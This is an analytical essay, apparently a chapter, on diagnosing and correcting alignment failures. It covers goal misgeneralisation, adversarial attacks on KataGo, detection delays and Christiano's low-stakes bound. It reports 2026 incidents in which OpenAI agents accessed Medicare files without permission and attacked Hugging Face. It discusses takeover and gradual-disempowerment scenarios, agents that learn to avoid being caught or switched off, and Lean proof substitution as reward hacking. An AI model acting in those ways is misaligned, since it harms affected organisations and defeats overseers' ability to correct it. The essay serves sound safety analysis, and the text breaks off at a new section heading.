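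Wen and colleagues came close to running the test with corrected verdicts when they trained models on actual correctness, which they could do because their tasks had known answers. The same condition holds in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which covers ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. The paper says its results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Its experiments also don't show whether the repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a developer who has fixed a fault should check for it again after further training.

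Corrected verdicts are missing for safety reports, but a developer can produce a few by training small models to lie in known ways and asking the agent to assess them. This makes the retraining test possible on a small scale, although a fault built on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can learn the wrong behaviour even when every reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines one way this happens. In a new situation, the agent still has the abilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal that also earned high reward in training. The definition concerns only behaviour and doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or want anything.

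In their main example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every time. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then substituted a bot that visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, steering skilfully around obstacles but repeatedly incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This was also a failure to generalise, but it doesn't count as goal misgeneralisation because the agent had lost its abilities.

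Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a similar result in CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent jumped over gaps and avoided enemies but ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand wall.

Anyone who watches these agents can see that they have failed, and adding new situations to training can fix such failures. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no points. Some agents trained only on the first 25 steps of the game, when monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters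 had gone. Agents trained with the same reward on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

Even if every verdict on the research agent's reports is right, an agent that tries to find out whether the model is safe and an agent that writes whatever the reviewer will approve could earn the same reward. Which of them training produces then depends on chance and on what the agent was like beforehand. If the reward is flawed because some verdicts are wrong, the agent that seeks approval can earn more, so training pushes towards it. Better verdicts remove this push, but they don't guarantee that the agent learns to care about the truth.

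### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its neural network on any position but did not use its internal weights. They trained an adversary by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary learned only from the moves it made itself. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

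The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the program's search. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary is a poor player and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

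People can learn the adversary's strategy too. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

The reward was not at fault, since KataGo trains on who wins and a game lost in this way counts as a loss. After Wang and colleagues first published the attack, KataGo's official training began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where the attack was in progress. A network from May 2023, using only 32 visits per move, then won all 50 games against the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

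Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, training an adversary against each defended program. The win rates below are for a program with 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | How it works | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks | KataGo's official training, up to May 2024, includes positions from earlier attacks | 56% |
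| Repeated attack and defence | An adversary and the program train against each other for nine rounds | 42% |
| A different kind of network | A vision transformer replaces KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

All three defences increased the computing power needed for attacks, and protecting the program against any fixed attack took little. In the repeated rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. The final program beat every earlier adversary but still lost to new versions of the ring trick, which look much like the old ones to a person. The new network also failed, which suggests that the old network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore such positions.

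So correct rewards don't protect an agent from an attacker, but they do make it obvious when a defence has failed, because the rules of Go settle who won even when the program assigns a high probability of winning to a losing position. A developer who retrains a research agent on new verdicts has no such reliable check. If the reviewers approve the next hundred reports, the agent may have stopped making the mistake, or it may have started making another that they miss.

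### Do the categories overlap?

A reward model learns from judgments of the agent's earlier outputs. As training changes the agent, its new outputs become less like the ones that were judged. This is distributional shift for the reward model but a flawed reward for the agent.

Adversarial attack and flawed reward also overlap, as the non-profit research institute FAR.AI argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most plans for alignment use helper systems to train or check a main system, and FAR.AI expects those helpers to be exploitable, as KataGo was. If a helper supplies the reward, the main system is partly trained to exploit the helper's mistakes. The attacker may be just "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network in small steps). FAR.AI subjectively rates the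 risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, and as low to medium for imitating people and for auditing tools that take no part in training.

Training an agent against a frozen reward model closely resembles Wang and colleagues' attack on a Go program. Their adversary played a frozen program repeatedly until it found positions that the program misjudged. The agent likewise tries many outputs, and training makes the ones that the reward model overrates more common. The adversary still had to win under the rules of Go, whereas the agent can earn a high reward for a bad output if the reward model overrates it.

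Plaut argues for treating many safety failures as distributional shift. Developers presumably would not have deployed a system they had seen behave badly in training, so if it behaves badly afterwards, the likely reason is some difference between training and deployment. He includes jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, and calls them "adversarial distribution shift". He also includes an agent that behaves well only under supervision, since its situation changes when it moves to unsupervised work. Leike, Martic and colleagues classify a very similar case, an agent that behaves differently when its supervisor is absent, as a specification problem, so careful classifications of the same behaviour can differ.

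Real failures will often have mixed causes, and arguing about the right label for each would waste time. But Plaut's argument assumes that developers would have noticed the bad behaviour in training. He makes an exception for faults that were present in training but that developers missed or accepted. An error that reviewers approve falls under this exception.

When shift in the judge overlaps with a flawed reward, developers can show people the new outputs that the reward model rated highly. If people reject the bad ones, the reward model has undergone a shift, and fresh human verdicts can correct it. FAR.AI expects such corrections to help, but warns that the agent may find new mistakes faster than people can correct them, or may learn to trick people as well. If people also approve the bad outputs, the developer still lacks a correct verdict, whether the problem is called a shift or an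 attack, and there is no attacker to remove other than the training process.

### When the cause changes the remedy

The most immediate difference is whether to continue training. If the failure comes from distributional shift, the developer can keep training on a wider range of situations. If it comes from a flawed reward, more training on the same verdicts will probably make the error more common, so the developer should pause until the verdicts improve.

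The cause also determines whether a warning system can help. Plaut proposes that agents should recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a mentor for help. He and his collaborators tested several methods for deciding when to ask in CoinRun, with moderate success at best. In one of the two best methods, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability, and in the other it asked at random moments during play. More elaborate detectors did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations would not flag a failure caused by a flawed reward, because the situation is familiar. If the agent did ask for help, the mentor might make the same mistake as the judge.

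Some plans deliberately accept a distributional shift to avoid a flawed reward. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways forward on hard-to-supervise tasks. Developers can improve the verdicts, or they can train the agent on easier tasks that people judge well and rely on what it learned to carry over to the harder ones. The second option introduces the shift, but it could be worthwhile because training no longer rewards convincing errors. However, people can't judge the harder tasks, so they may not be able to tell whether the agent has failed, unlike in the coin and spheres examples.

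Knowing the cause of a failure helps less when the harm is permanent. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that retraining can handle distributional shift when the stakes are low. When harm is permanent, an agent with a correct reward can keep learning and still learn too late. Shah and colleagues placed an agent in a small world where it earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer there were. The agent learned as it acted, and nobody could reset the world. It became good at cutting before it learned restraint, and in most copies of the world it cut down every tree. Where trees could regrow even after all of them were gone, the agent earned almost no reward for a long time but eventually learned to cut sustainably. In other runs, the researchers set the regrowth rate to zero once the last tree was gone. The agent still cut down every tree, and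 nothing it learned afterward could bring them back.

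## Working out whether a failure could be undone

Shah and colleagues' tree-cutting agent ended up in a trap, a state from which no later action can lead to a good outcome. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of reinforcement learning theory, strictly defines a trap as a state with very low reward and no way out.

Few real failures are total, so it helps to measure how much can still be recovered after a mistake. Let V(s) be the expected total reward of the best possible policy from state s onward. V drops only slightly after a recoverable mistake, but falls close to its lowest possible value after a step into a trap.

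Suppose the research agent wrongly reports that the next model is safe. If a colleague finds the error before release, the developer has lost perhaps a week's work and V hardly changes. If the developer releases the model and it copies itself to computers that nobody can trace, V may fall a lot, because even perfect decisions from then on start from a much worse position. The same report could lead to either outcome, so whether the error is recoverable depends on what people do with the report and how soon they discover the error.

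### Why trial and error cannot safely find the traps

The simplest example is "Heaven or Hell", from *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. If it picks the left-hand action with probability p, it ends up in Hell with probability p when Hell is on the left, and 1 − p when Hell is on the right. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so no way of choosing can guarantee better than even odds of avoiding Hell. The agent can't learn from experience either, because it gets only one try.

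Much of the theory assumes this problem away. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes the usual assumption, ergodicity, which means that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is recoverable. Other work resets the agent to its starting point at intervals, as a video game does. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe a less obvious way to assume away irreversible mistakes, by comparing the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell, where every action is equally bad, performs perfectly.

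An agent can also have a low average loss and still make a mistake that can't be undone. Many learning algorithms guarantee that the total loss over T decisions grows no faster than √T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. That still allows about 600 bad decisions in the first 365,000, and a single one could be catastrophic. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each decision, instead of adding up losses, to get the chance of avoiding it over the whole period. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and has a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each one, its chance of getting through ten days is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%.

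An agent that must be sure of finding the best policy has to enter the traps. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, a trap might contain hidden treasure, and the agent can't rule this out without looking. Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that are guaranteed to eventually act optimally, from whatever position they have reached, in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because something it has neglected might turn out to be better. It will eventually be destroyed unless it stops getting opportunities to do things that have at least a fixed chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of these opportunities incapacitation, because a real-world agent that can no longer destroy itself has lost most of its power to act. The theorem assumes that the agent can't get near-maximal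 reward forever, since an agent that found a way to do so could stop exploring.

No developer gives a research agent such a guarantee, and a language model starts with training text that covers much of what people know about which chemicals are poisonous and which commands erase a disk. People learned those things through mistakes, some of them fatal, that were then written down. There is no such record for a model more capable than any before it.

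The agent can also consult a mentor, as in both papers by Plaut and his collaborators, and apply the answer to similar situations. The 2024 paper proves that, in the worst case, an agent that consults its mentor less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, the agent can get arbitrarily close to the mentor's safety record while asking less and less often. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Both results compare the agent with its mentor, so neither protects against errors that the mentor would also make.

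### A setting in which no single decision matters much

In 2021, Paul Christiano proposed setting traps aside and solving the rest of the alignment problem first. He defined a low-stakes setting as one in which people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This excludes any system that could corrupt its own training or seize resources before anyone retrained it. Christiano wanted a part of the problem that researchers could state precisely, and didn't claim that the real world is low-stakes.

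The formal version uses three quantities:

- Uₜ(y) is the expected value of the future if the system gives output y at step t and then behaves exactly as it should at every later step.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the largest possible difference in Uₜ between two outputs, and so the most harm that one decision can do.
- k is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. By decision t + k, the developer has had time to train the system on everything up to decision t.

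Because Uₜ assumes perfect behaviour afterwards, ρ leaves out harm that good decisions could repair later. It therefore measures much the same thing as a fall in V. If a single decision can lead into a trap, ρ is close to the full amount at stake.

The goal is for the system to lose at most O(ρk√T) in total over T decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned system. The O means that the loss is at most some fixed multiple of ρk√T once T is large. Since this limit grows with √T, four times as many decisions allow twice the total loss. The product ρk is the most harm the system can do before retraining corrects it, and the bound is useful only if this harm is a small part of the total value at stake.

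### How retraining handles distributional shift

Let aₜ be the output that an aligned system would give at step t, and yₜ the output that the real system gives. The loss from that decision is Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ). Since Uₜ(yₜ) already assumes that everything after step t goes well, it equals Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁), the value at the next step if the system then acts correctly. When the losses from all T decisions are added together, the terms in between therefore cancel:

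sum of [ Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ) ] = U₁(a₁) − value actually obtained

The right-hand side is the total loss from having an imperfect system. It is a sum of separate losses, each no larger than ρ, and the developer can train the system to reduce them one at a time.

Stochastic gradient descent has a guarantee for this kind of problem. If the losses are convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no local minimum above the lowest point, the total loss grows with √T. The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that changes completely halfway through. After such a change the system may do badly for a while, but the developer collects new data and retrains it. The harm done in the meantime is small because each decision matters so little, so distributional shift is no longer a separate problem.

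This argument holds only if the training objective is correct, meaning that it is Uₜ itself or an unbiased estimate of it. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute Uₜ, because some decisions can't be judged until years later. He settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation, given what people know at the time.

The argument also assumes that the learner meets the √T guarantee, which nobody has proved for neural networks because their losses aren't convex. Christiano replies that whatever makes training fall short would hold back an aligned system about as much as the system actually trained, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training can find. He considered the experiments he knew of in 2021 broadly consistent with this, and said he would change his mind if new ones suggested otherwise.

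Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and each can destroy at most one millionth of the value at stake. If the developer corrects a fault within two days, the system makes at most 2,000 decisions before the correction, so the fault can destroy at most 2,000 × 0.000001, or 0.2%, of that value.

That limit applies to one fault, and a system may develop many. The system makes 365,000 decisions a year, so √T is about 604. With the hidden constant set to 1, ρk√T is about 120% of the value at stake, so the formula does not rule out losing all of it. The formula becomes reassuring only if the total value keeps growing as the system makes more decisions.

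For convex losses, the developer can get a tighter bound by running k separate learners in rotation, so that each one receives its feedback before its next turn. Each learner makes T/k decisions and loses about ρ√(T/k), so together they lose about ρ√(kT). In this example, that total is 2.7% over a year.

### When nobody notices the error

Retraining can correct a fault only if someone has recognised it. If nobody notices a harmful act for 300 days, the developer may have a complete record of it throughout that time, but training on the record will not help while the judge still approves of the act. The detection delay therefore has to be added to the retraining delay:

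largest loss from one fault = ρ × decisions per day × (detection delay + retraining delay)

In the example, a detection delay of 300 days raises the limit from 0.2% to 30.2%. Instant retraining would reduce it only to 30.0%, while noticing the fault in half the time would reduce it to 15.2%. The developer can also use the formula to calculate how quickly a fault must be noticed. A developer prepared to lose at most 1% has ten days in total, which leaves eight to notice the fault if retraining takes two.

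The limit is 30% if every decision in those 302 days does as much harm as it can, and about 1.5% if the fault affects only one decision in twenty. But ρ, the harm a bad decision can do, may rise far above one millionth during the delay. A company that relies on an agent's reports for ten months may dismiss the people who used to check them, or build its next models on the wrong conclusions.

Retraining never corrects a fault that the judge can never detect. Suppose the judge always slightly prefers a wrong output, and each such output destroys a ten-millionth of the value at stake, which is a tenth of ρ. Even if retraining teaches the system exactly what the judge rewards, the total loss grows in proportion to T.

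| Time in use | Loss from learning and delay, ρ√(kT) | Loss from constant bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 200 days | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 year | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 10 years | 8.5% | 36.5% |

After the first 200 days the bias is the larger problem, even though it does only a tenth of the maximum harm at each decision. Low stakes therefore give people time to correct a flawed reward but don't help them find the flaw. Christiano recognised that even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, AI could still cause huge trouble through small steps that people can't understand.

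The research agent's most important report is high-stakes. If that report alone determines whether the developer releases a dangerous model, ρ may be close to the total possible loss, even if the developer can retrain the agent quickly. Blocking or delaying risky actions can reduce ρ or give people more time to notice an error.

### Two detection delays from 2026

A failure can go undetected for weeks. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent in internal training and evaluation gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents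 tabled in parliament, reports that the agency's security staff didn't see the email until the next day, and that the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

The other incident was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, as Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, reported for Reuters. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. According to two of Reuters' sources, OpenAI realised only after this announcement that its own agent was responsible. The two companies first communicated about the attack on or around 20 July, about nine days after it began, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. Hugging Face had noticed earlier, but only the developer could retrain or restrict the agents, so the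 delay that matters for correction is OpenAI's, which was between five and about nine days. (OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained several inaccuracies but didn't identify them.)

With the invented ρ from the worked example, the loss would be at most 1.1% if detection took nine days and at most 5.6% if it took 54 days. These percentages are not estimates of the harm in either incident.

The known harm in Australia was limited. In a statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said that the model accessed no individual patient or client records. However, it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved, after reporting no evidence of this in its email of 10 September. An agency can replace exposed credentials, but only once it knows about them. A first estimate of what needs repair may therefore be too low, even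 when the developer has records of what the model did and is looking for damage.

OpenAI found the Medicare access only because the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review earlier activity. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025. Any incident from that month still unknown at the hearing had gone unnoticed for more than 300 days.

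Known delays also come only from incidents that somebody eventually found, so they probably understate how long such failures can last. These failures were easy to recognise once anyone looked, because the agents had entered systems without permission. A flawed safety report can be harder to recognise, because a reviewer can read it many times without noticing that its conclusion doesn't follow.

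### Sudden, gradual or correctable failure

Researchers disagree about whether there will be time to correct failures of advanced AI. Much of the dispute is about how large ρ will become and how long errors will go unnoticed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect developers to get only one decisive attempt. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they distinguish the period before an AI system could kill everyone if it tried from the period after. Developers can learn by trial and error only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second, when the system is in a situation that no test has reproduced. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. In the terms used here, ρ is then everything at stake, so fast retraining doesn't help.

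Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive piecemeal, because developers could then learn from partial failures, and other systems might contain each failure. The most direct evidence for the argument would be a system that behaves well until it can take control, but that evidence would come too late. Safety methods that work for several generations of models and then suddenly fail on the next would be an earlier warning. If studies of weaker models kept correctly predicting the faults of stronger ones, that would count against the argument.

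*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) describes a slower route. In this scenario, AI systems design factories, write most code and make most trades before anything goes badly wrong. Few people understand these activities in detail, so developers increasingly judge the systems by results and leave most of the monitoring to other AI systems. When people catch bad behaviour, they give it a low reward. A system might learn from this to behave well or to avoid getting caught, and Christiano doesn't know which is more likely. If it learns to avoid getting caught, each correction makes the remaining bad behaviour harder to detect.

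His story may still end suddenly, with many systems turning against people at once, but by then people have long depended on those systems. He thinks clear experimental evidence will probably appear in advance if the dangers are real. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still object that nobody will have tested the remedy on the system that matters.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control permanently even if no AI system schemes or tries to seize power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Competition makes each step attractive to whoever takes it, so no single decision looks like the mistake. By the time people want to reverse these changes, they may no longer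 have the influence to do so.

Slow change also gives people time to object, and they have reversed harmful trends before. The argument for gradual decline would gain support if performance measures kept improving while careful independent audits found things getting worse, or if organisations tried to return work to people and failed. It would lose support if returning work to people proved easy even after years of reliance on AI.

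John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, is more concerned with problems that stay hidden. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he argues that humanity probably survives if this process works for AI, so researchers should study the cases in which it doesn't. These include a sudden takeover and problems that nobody notices, which training on human approval can make more common. In one of his examples, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator and gets a design that works, but never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Testing the generator as a power source wouldn't reveal the danger.

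The Medicare incident modestly supports Wentworth's view, since neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the access when it happened. The evidence would be stronger if serious faults were discovered mainly by accident. It would count against his view if thorough searches of old records found nothing that ordinary monitoring had missed, provided the searchers could recognise the faults.

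Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect ordinary correction to work much better. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, because organisations have to change before they can make full use of it, as factories did with electricity. People are especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes are dangerous, which limits the harm from any one failure and leaves time to notice it. They recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit and repair failures that nobody prevented. OpenAI made this kind of correction when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. The review after the Hugging Face attack also supports their view, since one incident led OpenAI to find others and warn the organisations affected.

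The case for the normal-technology view is weakest for AI research itself, where agents already do much of the coding and developers don't have to wait for hospitals or regulators to change. The view would gain support if each failure were detected sooner than the last, and if developers could reverse failures even in their own research. If a safety report were wrong, for example, they would have to withdraw the released model, find every later decision that relied on the report, and repair most of the damage.

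## Choosing what to reward: measured outcomes or approved steps

When a failure can't be undone, developers have to choose the right reward before training starts, because they can't wait for a failure to show them that the reward was wrong. They can reward results that they can confirm without understanding how the agent reached them. Or they can reward each step that a judge expects to be useful, and leave the eventual result out of the reward.

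An agent rewarded for measured outcomes can discover methods that nobody understands, and some of these may exploit flaws in the measurement. An agent rewarded for steps that a judge approves mostly learns methods that make sense to the judge, so it misses some excellent ideas as well as bad ones.

### What different checks leave out

| What earns the reward | What the check covers | What it leaves out |
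|---|---|---|
| A proof checker accepts a proof | Every logical step up to the formal statement | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether it is new or important |
| A program passes its tests | The program's behaviour on the inputs in the tests | All other inputs, and any tests that the agent wrote or changed |
| An instrument reading improves | The reading | Whether the thing itself improved, and any harm that nobody measures |
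| A released model causes no known incident | Whatever people have noticed so far | Harm that stays hidden, and harm that nobody can repair |

An agent can earn full reward while failing on anything in the right-hand column, so a developer should work out what a check misses before training on it. For the research agent's safety report, only the check in the last row directly tests the conclusion, and it happens only after release.

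### Proofs with and without a machine check

A reward based on formal proof omits the least. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a computer verifies that each step follows from the ones before it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the others could contain errors.

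A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a single sign error. The error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The company also revised fourteen others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. The proof checker Lean would have rejected a formal proof containing that sign error, because the next step would not have followed.

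When a result has no formal proof, experts have to check it, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that Lean has not verified, which make up more than half of the total.

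Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The number of failures matters whenever a check can accept a wrong answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes wrong proofs for the other 3,700. A careful reviewer who accepts every correct proof and only 3% of the wrong ones would still accept 111 wrong proofs, or 27% of everything accepted. Lean would accept none of them, however many the model produced. Reinforcement learning involves far more attempts, so a false approval rate low enough for ordinary peer review can still ruin a reward.

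The manuscripts show how much of an impressive collection can remain unverified by machine. Because they came from an evaluation, they don't show how a model would behave if its developer trained it on whether Lean accepts its proofs.

### Did the agent prove the right thing?

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but somebody has to write that statement. Small differences between ordinary mathematics and the proof language Lean can change what the statement means. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement "a − b is at least 0 for all natural numbers a and b" is therefore a theorem in Lean, although it is false in ordinary arithmetic.

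An agent that writes both the statement and the proof could earn its reward by making the statement easier to prove. A developer can prevent this by having people set the statement in advance, but people make mistakes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, took 50 of the 68 problem statements for one mathematics benchmark from a Google collection and had AI translate the other 18 into Lean. The translations passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warned that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors might remain.

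Even when the formal statement is right, a Lean proof may not support the written proof that comes with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) demonstrates this with an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When a user asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, the model found the correct factors and produced a valid proof, which confirmed the claim but not the original argument.

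This happens because the model keeps revising its formal proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare that proof with the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by replacing it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that accepting any valid proof gives the AI an incentive to do this. Replacing the argument resembles reward hacking if the developer wanted to know whether the written argument was correct.

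Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous mathematical result, its September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different formula and proof in Lean. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs.

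So the theorem probably stands, but mathematicians who build on a lemma from the paper can't assume that Lean has verified it. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This rules out a method that works on every text, but it doesn't prevent careful people from translating a particular statement correctly, which is all a developer needs to use Lean as a reward.

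The same difficulty is worse for a safety report. A developer could verify by machine that the next model passed every test on a list, but this would not prove that the model is safe, and no one knows how to state "the model is safe" formally.

### Rewards taken from the world

Silver and Sutton would extend outcome rewards well beyond mathematics by using measurable consequences. For example, an agent that helps a user get fitter could receive a reward based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objects that an agent can raise these numbers without helping the user. It can attach a wearable step tracker to a paint shaker, or drug the user to increase the hours of sleep. It could also force the user to exercise and stop anyone from switching it off.

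Silver and Sutton can reply that their plan lets the user's satisfaction correct the reward. If the system raises the step count by putting the user's tracker on a paint shaker, the user will presumably be dissatisfied, and the reward can change. Most of the training then comes from plentiful measurements, with a small amount of human feedback to correct the reward when those measurements are misleading. This is a good reply for a step counter, since people know whether they have been walking.

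Byrnes answers that developers already work this way. They train an agent, see what it does, and if they don't like it, they switch it off, change the reward and try again. He thinks this will keep working for a while. But an agent that plans well enough would try to avoid being corrected, perhaps by hiding what it is doing until nobody can easily switch it off, by which point it would be too late to change the reward.

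His prediction goes further than the evidence, because no experiment has yet produced the kind of agent it depends on. Such an agent would learn mainly from its own experience and have no built-in concern for people. He distinguishes it from today's language models, which get most of their habits from human writing.

The plan also has a simpler weakness that doesn't require a scheming agent. The user's satisfaction is itself a judgment, so it can't correct an error that the user doesn't notice. Measurements from the world add a lot of information when people can recognise a bad result, but they can't correct the mistakes of the person interpreting them.

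### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar and colleagues propose training without using the eventual outcome as a signal. They call their method MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each action only according to the reward for that action. The foresight comes from a judge, who estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.

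At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

rᵢ + E[ γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … ]

while MONA favours the action that maximises

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward, and Aᵢ is the judge's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The judge makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. An agent trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, but it learns them because each step looked promising to the judge.

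MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, where the hack requires at least two steps. An agent might first weaken a test and later exploit the weakness. In ordinary training, the reward for the exploit also reinforces the earlier sabotage. MONA prevents this, even if nobody notices the sabotage.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher on its objective by setting that quantity directly. At step i, an ordinary agent has a control incentive over the current state and reward and over all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has one over the current state, the current reward and the judge's approval, but over nothing later. The proof is short because later rewards don't appear in the MONA objective.

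Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the judge into approving its current action. The theorem also describes what training rewards, which isn't necessarily what the trained agent does. A model that already has a habit of setting up chances to cheat later, perhaps from its earlier training, may keep it, because MONA only avoids rewarding the habit.

### A two-step case

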